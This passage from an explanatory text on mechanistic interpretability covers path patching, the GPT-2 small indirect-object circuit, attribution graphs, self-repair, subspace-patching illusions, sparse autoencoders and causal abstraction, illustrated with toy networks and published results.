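In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but often they don't. Suppose a direct and an indirect route each carry the same signal, 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both carry a 1. When the signal changes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because changing one route alone leaves the output at 0. If instead the output is 1 when either route carries a 1, the total effect is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are each 1 and add up to 2.

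These two cases also show the difference between necessity and sufficiency. When both routes have to carry a 1, each is necessary but not sufficient. When either is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary, so ablating one route has no effect even though the network uses both. Removing a signal from a normal run tests whether it is necessary, and patching it into a run that lacks it tests whether it is sufficient, given everything else in that run. A researcher who only removes signals can easily miss redundant ones.

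### Isolating what one component receives from another

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it. To find out what one head receives from another, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It works as follows for a sending head and a receiving head:

1. Run the model on the original text and on an altered text, and save the activations from both runs.
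2. Run the original text again, giving the sending head its output from the altered text and holding every other head to its original output.
3. Save the input that the receiving head gets in this run.
4. Run the original text a last time, changing only the receiving head's input to the saved one. Let everything after it compute normally, and measure the change in the model's output.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step stops a change in the sender from reaching the receiver through a third head. The change can still pass through the multi-layer perceptrons between them, which recompute as usual. The result is therefore the effect of one head on another and on whatever follows, and "direct" means only that no other attention head lies in between.

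### How GPT-2 small finds an indirect object

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

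An attention head's weights depend on how well the query vector at the receiving token matches the key vector at each token it could take information from. The head then moves value vectors from those tokens to the receiving token. Another head can therefore influence this one by changing its queries, keys or values, and path patching can test each route separately.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For the altered text, they used the same sentence template with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of these, which they called Name Movers, gave 59% of their attention to "Mary" on average. To check whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the team multiplied the activations at name tokens by each head's matrices. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95%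 of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Next they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries and found four. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and the team called them S-Inhibition heads, with S for subject. Another round of path patching found the heads that supply the S-Inhibition heads' values. The full circuit has 26 heads:

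| Heads | Where they act | What they take in | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Previous Token | Token after the first "John" | The token before | Information about that name |
| 3 Duplicate Token | Second "John" | The first "John" | Where the first "John" was |
| 4 Induction | Second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Where the first "John" was |
| 4 S-Inhibition | Last token | The second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
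| 3 Name Mover | Last token | The names, as steered by the S-Inhibition heads | A higher score for the name attended to |
| 2 Negative Name Mover | Last token | The names | A lower score for the name attended to |
| 8 Backup Name Mover | Last token | The names, in varying ways | Little, until the Name Movers are knocked out |

The Name Movers could avoid "John" because of the name itself or because of where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from specially altered sentences. Swapping the order of the first two names reverses the position signal but keeps the repeated name. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the positions but makes the name signal irrelevant. Making Mary the giver and John the recipient reverses both. These were the average logit differences in favour of the right name:

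| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name on average, while reversing only the name signal halved its preference for the right one. The Name Movers therefore rely on both signals, but more on position, at least in sentences built from these 15 templates. The position signal seems to be relative, because patching from sentences with a longer opening made no difference as long as the distance between the two mentions of John stayed the same.

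Wang and colleagues used the same method to trace the position signal one step further back. Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads. Patching them with different names in the same positions had less than 8%. Wang and colleagues say they didn't work out how the Induction heads produce this signal. They also left the multi-layer perceptrons running throughout, and the model can't do the task without them.

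Knowing the circuit does help to predict the model's behaviour. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When the team inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

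### How the circuit has held up

To test whether the 26 heads are enough, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, and also the 26 at tokens where the circuit doesn't use them, using averages from sentences with three different names. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a score that researchers call faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also knocked out the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the two stayed similar. They did when the heads were chosen at random or as whole classes. But a search for the worst combinations found some where the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the full model's original 3.56, so the circuit was missing something that the model can use.

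Miller and colleagues showed how much the 87% depends on the method. The score fell when they resampled instead of averaging, and it also fell when they ablated the other heads at every token. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the specified tokens, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This is worrying because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

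The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after the circuit's output is divided by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while calculating the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, in which large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and Miller and colleagues found large variation between sentences. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.

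In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small made 884 in 100,000 sentences. The results for the original circuit depended on what replaced the ablated heads:

| Replacement values | Faithfulness | Right answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
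| Values from another sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two possible names, so a coin flip would reproduce half of the mistakes. With averages, the circuit gets the right answer on about 85% of the sentences that the model gets wrong. It solves the task better than the model does, which counts against it as an explanation of the model.

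Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the mistakes are rare and mostly near-ties, which any simplification could flip. They compared the mistakes with correct answers that were equally close, and a gap remained in every version of the test on this task. They then searched for what the simplification had left out. Restoring 63 combinations of head and token raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, and lowered the share of correct answers reproduced by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

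The restored heads show that the Name Movers' choice depends on more than the repeated name. Some of these heads carry information about the object that John hands over. Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. They did this in the 137 sentences whose mistakes the larger circuit newly reproduced, and it corrected 107 of them. When they held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So a signal about the object affects the S-Inhibition heads, which affect the Name Movers, and sometimes this makes the model choose the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object is responsible.

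The list of heads has held up better than the claim that they simply find the repeated name and output the other one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on versions of the task where that procedure should fail. That work found that the model still used every head in the circuit, with some additional connections, and that mean ablation can make the circuit look better than it is.

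### Attribution graphs

Tracing the indirect-object circuit took many separate experiments, and the circuit's parts are whole heads, which often respond to several kinds of thing. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025 by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a different approach. It uses attribution graphs, which map the signals behind a single output using units that are easier to interpret than heads or neurons.

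The first step is to train a substitute for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the substitute's output at that layer and all later ones. The substitute is trained to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs with only a few units active at a time. Many of these units respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The replacement model is the original model with the substitute in place of its perceptrons.

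This model is only a rough copy. For one smaller Anthropic model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test texts. To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by adding an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real perceptron's output and the substitute's. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the vectors, at their values in the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

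With all this fixed, each active unit affects later units in a purely linear way. The edge from one unit to another has the strength

*edge = activation of the sending unit × weight of the connection*,

where the weight combines every linear route between the two, including routes through attention heads. The receiving unit's input is the sum of its incoming edges and a constant. An edge is therefore a direct effect in the sense defined above, but it belongs to the corrected replacement model. Whether the original model has the same dependency is a further question.

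The graph doesn't explain the error terms. They have edges leading out, since they affect later units, but none leading in, so any computation the substitute failed to capture appears as an unexplained input. The graph also leaves out why each head attended where it did, because it takes the attention weights as given. For the indirect-object task, that would omit the S-Inhibition heads' influence on the Name Movers' queries, which is the main reason the circuit is interesting.

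Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this later in 2025 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If each vector is a sum of contributions from units, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a unit at the receiving token and a unit at the attended token. A large term identifies a pair of signals that made the head attend to that token. As before, error terms contain whatever the units don't capture.

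The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it could have associated Dallas directly with Austin. The graph contained both routes. Units for Dallas fed units for Texas, which fed units that promote the answer "Austin". Units for the word "capital" fed others that promote naming a capital, and these also supported "Austin". A separate edge ran directly from Dallas to "Austin".

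Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the Texas units weakened the units for "Austin" but had little effect on the units for naming a capital, as the graph predicted. They also replaced the Texas signal with signals from other prompts. The model answered "Sacramento" when given the California signal and "Atlanta" when given the Georgia signal. Some swaps needed a stronger signal than the units normally produce.

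The swaps are the strongest evidence. If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, inserting the signal for California should not have produced Sacramento, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. So the later layers can use a signal about the state to choose the capital. Some swaps needed stronger signals, which is consistent with the direct route from Dallas also contributing. However, Dallas is a favourable example. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

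### How well the methods score

Testing every connection in a large model by patching is slow, so researchers use algorithms to find circuits. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a signal *s* with *s′* from the slope of the output:

*estimated effect = (s′ − s) · (slope of the output with respect to s)*

This is exact for a linear component like the toy one, but only approximate for most others. It needs only a few runs of the model to give an estimate for every component. Mask optimisation instead trains switches, one for each connection, to keep as few connections as possible while preserving the output.

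Researchers often test such algorithms by checking whether they recover the indirect-object circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares the heads found by six algorithms with those on the original list. Miller and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this kind of comparison, because an algorithm that uses a different ablation may correctly find a different circuit. In their tiny compiled transformer, three algorithms seemed to miss part of the known circuit, but all three scored perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms.

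*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that doesn't depend on one list of heads. It covers four tasks and five models, and has two tracks. The first scores circuits of different sizes by how well they preserve the model's behaviour, and attribution and mask optimisation methods did best. The second tests whether a method can find the signal for a given variable, such as the state in the Dallas example. A method does well if patching the part of the activation it finds changes the output as a change in that variable should. Distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions for this purpose, did best. Units from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without reference to the variable, did no better than individual neurons.

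The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on both tracks, finding circuits and locating variables. Combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped in finding circuits. For locating variables, the gains came from methods that can pick out signals nonlinearly. These gains are hard to interpret, because a flexible enough method may impose a variable on the network instead of finding one.

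Zhang and colleagues also ran their test on tasks from the benchmark, including a set of difficult science questions. For these questions, they extracted a circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Mistakes made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, so their rarity can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from how close the choices were, since matching correct and wrong choices for closeness narrowed several of the gaps on these questions.

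## When interventions give the wrong answer

Ablation and patching both test for counterfactual dependence, which is whether the output would have been different if the signal had been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation around this idea in 1973, and interpretability researchers mostly take it for granted. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that it misleads them in predictable ways. Removing a signal may not change the output even though the signal helped produce it. The opposite error occurs when a patch changes the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

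### Two causes where one would do

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and both rocks hit it. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so the breaking doesn't depend on either throw. But it would be odd to conclude that neither of them broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

For a network version, let *b* = 1 if a request contains a word for poison and *c* = 1 if it contains a word for a weapon. A component flags any request that has either:

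*y = OR(b, c)*

On the request "Is poison quicker than a gun?", both signals are 1. Setting just *b* or just *c* to 0 leaves *y* at 1, and *y* changes only when both are set to 0.

Now suppose that Suzy's rock gets there first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, but this time only Suzy broke it. This is preemption. To build it into the network, replace *c* with a backup signal *g* that stays silent unless *b* is missing:

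*g = c(1 − b)* and *y = OR(b, g)*

On the same request, *b* is 1 and *g* is 0. If a researcher sets *b* to 0, *g* rises to 1 and *y* doesn't change.

| Intervention on the poison-or-gun request | *y* without the backup | *y* with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set *b* to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the other signal (*c* or *g*) to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *b* to 0 and hold the other signal at its original value | 1 | 0 |

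Ordinary ablation can't tell the two networks apart. The last row can, because it stops the backup from responding.

More varied requests would help find the missing dependence. On a request that mentions poison but no weapon, removing *b* changes *y* in both networks. Mueller recommends diverse data for this reason. A unit that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms may look interchangeable on questions about countries but respond differently to other questions.

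Real units are rarely this all-or-nothing. Two neurons might each push a later unit close to its maximum, so removing one barely changes it. But Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, and removing one still makes a measurable difference. Researchers already knew of preemption from the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

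### What counts as an actual cause

The question of what caused this output on this occasion is one of actual causation, and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed the best-known definition. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of signals having certain values is an actual cause of an output if it meets three conditions:

1. The signals really had those values, and the output really occurred.
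2. Giving the signals some other values would have changed the output, while some set of other signals (possibly none) is held at the values it actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set would meet the second condition.

In the network with the backup, holding *g* at its actual value of 0 and setting *b* to 0 turns *y* to 0. So *b* is an actual cause by itself, and *c* is not, because changing *c* makes no difference while *b* is 1. This fits the intuition that the component based its output on the word for poison. In the network without the backup, changing *b* alone does not change *y* because *c* is still 1, and likewise for changing *c* alone. Changing both does change *y*, so the cause is the pair. The earlier, 2005 version of the definition sometimes allowed other signals to be held at values they did not actually have, and it counted *b* and *c* as two separate causes. I see no fact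 about the network that could decide between these two descriptions.

The answer also depends on which signals the researcher has listed. The two networks are identical as functions of *b* and *c*, so someone who didn't know about *g* would give the same answer for both. In a real model, the researcher has to find the backup before she can hold it fixed.

### Chains that don't carry through

A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since he would have survived without it. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive.

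Likewise, in the earlier component *z = y − v·h*, *z* depends on *y* and *y* depends on *b*, but *z* doesn't depend on *b*. Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that guarantee dependence carries from the first link of a chain to the last. The first link must be able to produce every value of the middle link, and every route from the first link to the last must pass through the middle one. Single neurons and heads rarely meet these conditions, because so many routes run in parallel. Every route does pass through the whole residual stream between two layers, but the stream contains too much to interpret as one signal.

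This is a problem for anyone who keeps only the parts of a circuit that affect the final output. Mueller looked at a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The circuit included a layer-3 unit for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. He traced what that unit's activation depended on and found detectors for particular numbers. These fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing lists. He also found units that respond to citations, which may only reflect the texts he used. But keeping every local dependence would soon make the graph unreadable.

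### Self-repair

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit take over from the three Name Movers. In normal runs, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three Name Movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, as the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the Name Movers look about three times as important when the backups can't respond (a loss of 0.85 instead of 0.28). This is the experiment in the last row of the table above, carried out on a real model.

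Researchers call such compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player plays, they measured each layer's importance by how much it added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The logit usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although they had expected it to fall by at least as much, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late perceptron layers that normally lower the preferred token's score lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout,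 a method that randomly switches off units during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected of producing backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined

*self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect*.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so removing a head that had supported the correct token improved the prediction.

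Some of this repair involves no other component taking over. Before a model turns its final vector into logits, it divides the vector by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If *S* and *S′* are the factors before and after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

*change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the direct effect*.

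With a logit of 15, a ratio *S/S′* of 1.02 and the head from the last example, the change is 0.3 − 0.51, or about −0.2, so rescaling alone produces the whole 0.3 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. But rescaling isn't mainly what drives the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factors fixed.

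### Backups or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that counteract earlier heads. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. This looks like self-repair by a backup component, but the neuron was already counteracting the head before the removal.

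Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' signal gradually from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, rather than deleting it. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at settings in between fairly well, with an *R²* of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

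The test covers one task and one token of output, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that other smooth curves might fit as well. They also selected units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But results from GPT-2 small support the same conclusion. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed a straight line, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but in their measurements the backups contributed 0.57 in normal runs and responded more as more Name Movers were removed. The toy signal *g*, which is silent until *b* disappears, is probably too simple a model of them.

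Cancellation is also common without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven families of open models, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly undid the one before. The paper didn't find this in GPT-2, so this cancellation can't explain the backup heads there.

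When later components act as counterweights to a head, there are two correct measures of how much the output relies on that head. Its direct contribution to the logit is *x*, but removing it changes the logit by only 0.3*x* because the later components respond. A claim of reliance has to specify whether those components were free to respond.

### A patch that works through an unused path

Subspace patching can make the opposite error, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed. Consider an activation with three coordinates and a component that reads it:

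*h = (x, 0, x)* and *y = 2h₂ + h₃*

The input *x* is 1 or −1. The component ignores *h₁*, and *h₂* is always 0, so *y* equals *x* and comes entirely from *h₃*.

We now patch along the direction *w* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve *h₃*, from a source with *x* = −1 into a base with *x* = 1. The base has component 1/√2 along *w* and the source has −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 times *w*, which is (−1, −1, 0). The activation becomes (0, −1, 1), and *y* = −2 + 1 = −1.

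| What the patch replaces | *h* afterwards | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₁* | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₂* | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| *h₃* | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Patching along *w* has exactly the same effect on *y* as patching the signal the component uses. This is because the patch takes the difference between the two inputs in *h₁*, which affects nothing, and writes it into *h₂*, which can affect the output but otherwise never varies. Makelov and colleagues call *h₁* a disconnected direction and *h₂* a dormant one.

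They expect this to happen often inside multi-layer perceptrons. In GPT-2 small, each perceptron has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on what it writes. They trained a direction in one such layer that seemed to carry the position of the names in the indirect-object task, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction for the same information that passed further tests, so they don't reject subspace patching altogether.

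In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that intuitively good explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions.

The toy example shows why the definition is open to dispute. Someone could instead describe the first two coordinates by the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Both signals then vary with *x*, but one adds *x* to the output and the other subtracts it, so they cancel. The patch flips only the first. On this description, the patch reveals a real dependence that another cancels, as with *z = y − v·h*. Makelov and colleagues mention this possibility, but find it implausible that nearly every perceptron layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Their view seems better. The pair in the toy example comes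 from a choice of axes, and a similar choice is available wherever one direction is disconnected and another is dormant. The cancelling signals in *z*, by contrast, arrive by separate routes that anyone can find without looking for the effect.

### Activations that never occur

The patched vector (0, −1, 1) differs from every activation the toy network produces by itself. Ablations often create such abnormal states too. Rushing and Nanda point out that a model never encounters these states in training, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Even mean ablation can create them. For example, if two neurons' joint activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, where no actual activation lies.

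Ahmad and colleagues give a way to measure how far an ablation goes. Suppose a neuron has the activation *s* on a true statement and *s′* on its false counterpart. Setting it to *v* leaves it with a signal of strength

*λ = (2v − s − s′) / (s − s′)*.

*λ* is 1 at the normal value, −1 at the opposite statement's value, and 0 halfway between them. If *s* = 5 and *s′* = 3, then removing the difference between true and false means setting the neuron to 4. Zero ablation is meant to remove the signal, but it gives *λ* = −4, which pushes the neuron four times as far towards "false" as a false statement would. The stronger-than-normal signals in some of the Texas swaps are open to a similar objection.

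### Checks and what they cost

The sure way to find redundant signals is to remove them in every combination, which is impossible at scale. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Testing whole paths is no easier. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with path length.

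A much cheaper check, which Mueller recommends, is to insert each signal as well as removing it, which only doubles the number of runs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) derives the gap between the two results, which it calls the interaction:

*interaction = Y(both) − Y(signal only) − Y(rest only) + Y(neither)*

Here "rest" means everything that reaches the output without passing through the signal. The effect of removing the signal equals the effect of inserting it plus the interaction. For *y = OR(b, c)*, inserting *b* has an effect of 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so removing *b* has no effect. If the output needs both signals, the interaction is +1, and only removal has an effect.

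In real models, removal and insertion can rank the same heads differently. On the indirect-object task with three unrelated names as the altered text, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Removal underestimates the importance of the backup heads, while insertion assigns almost no importance to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads, which matter only when other heads are active. When the altered text differed from the original by a single word, as in tests of singular and plural, the rankings agreed almost perfectly.

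To look for backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the normal model and once with a known set of heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This takes 284 evaluations for 141 candidates. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the normal model alone. But someone has to supply the known set, and the method did much worse in twelve further tests, where its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head carried out.

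Checking for a subspace illusion takes a few extra runs. If the researcher knows the weights that read the activation, she can delete the disconnected part of her direction and patch along the rest. In the toy example, this leaves only *h₂*, and the effect vanishes. A patch along *h₃* has no disconnected part, so the deletion leaves it unchanged. She can also patch the whole component. If that does nothing but patching a single direction inside it changes the output, she should suspect the direction. These checks are less clear-cut when the activation passes through nonlinear steps, because a direction may be disconnected on some inputs but not others.

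To keep activations within their normal range, researchers can replace signals with values from real inputs, hold the rescaling factors fixed, or patch single paths instead of whole components. These precautions help, but the network can still end up in an abnormal state, because values that are each normal may never occur together. The precautions also conflict with the best test for preemption, which is to remove *b* while holding the backup at 0. This is the only row of the first table that distinguishes a backup from a second cause, but it puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

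## Which description of the signal is the right one

Researchers have to decide what counts as a signal before they can ablate or patch one. They can divide the same activation into neurons, directions, or units learned by a second network, and their choice can change what they conclude a component relies on.

### Choosing the units

Each kind of unit comes with an assumption about how the network is organised:

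| Unit | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Each neuron has one job |
| Attention head | The things one head does belong together |
| Direction | A property has the same vector in every context |
| Sparse-autoencoder unit | Each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set |
| Piece of the weights | Only a few pieces of the weight matrices matter on any one input |

The assumption about neurons often fails, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One reason is that a layer may encode more properties than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes three properties as vectors at 120 degrees to each other:

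*p₁ = (1, 0)*, *p₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)*, *p₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)*

The first neuron responds to all three properties and the second to two of them. But a later unit can still tell the properties apart if only one is present. If it computes *p₁·h* and replaces negative results with zero, it outputs 1 for the first property and 0 for the other two. Properties that occur together interfere with each other. For *h = p₁ + p₂*, the same unit outputs only 0.5.

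Researchers call this superposition, and it works best for properties that rarely occur together. Saurez and colleagues similarly argue that a model has to score far more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so tokens must share directions. This sharing causes little interference if few of the shared properties are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It turns an activation *h* into a longer list of numbers *z*, one for each of its units, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

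*z = ReLU(Eh + c)* and *ĥ = Dz*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *E*, *c* and *D* are learned. The columns of *D*, each of length one, are the directions that the units stand for. Training minimises

*|h − ĥ|² + λ · (sum of the numbers in z)*.

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most of *z* to zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a unit is active and name the unit.

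This objective doesn't depend on what any later component reads, which can matter even in the toy case. In that case, *h = a·u + b·v*, where *a* (harm) and *b* (a listed word) agree on 95% of requests, and the component computes *v·h*. An autoencoder with one unit for *u* and one for *v* copies every activation perfectly, and its units' activations add up to 1.0 on average. If we add a unit for the direction (*u + v*)/√2, active only when both properties are present, the copy is still perfect but the average falls to 0.72, so training favours the version with three units. In those units, the component relies on one signal for harmful requests with a listed word and another for harmless requests with a listed word, rather than on the single signal for listed words that it computes.

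Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in tests on real models. Their units did no better than neurons in the MIB benchmark, and Saurez and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and others in which the units did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing. However, Saurez and colleagues also report that autoencoders trained without class labels found directions close to the model's own vectors for the words that name the classes, such as "France". The learned directions therefore seem to correspond to something in the activations, but there is little evidence that they are the signals components read.

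Dividing the weights starts from the component that reads the signal. Researchers write the weight matrices as a sum of simpler pieces, trained so that a few pieces are enough to reproduce the output on any one input. A component that computes *v·h* has only one piece, *v*, so researchers don't risk inventing a unit for *u + v*, though they still have to work out what *v* represents.

### When an algorithm describes a network

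Causal abstraction tests a description of several signals at once. It compares a network *L* with a simpler algorithm *H*. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations in the network, with a function that translates the activations into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* on these groups,

*τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))*.

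"Run" means computing every value in the model. *τ* translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and *ω* translates the interventions. So we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't by itself show where in the network a variable is, so the alignment also has to give each variable a separate group.

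*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, works through a small example. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. The answer is yes for a pair of circles and a pair of squares, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle.

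The algorithm uses three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With inputs *A₁* to *A₄*, each 0 or 1, it computes

*B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)*, *B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)* and *C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)*.

The network has no gates. Its first layer has four units:

*h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)*, *h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)*, *h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)*, *h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)*

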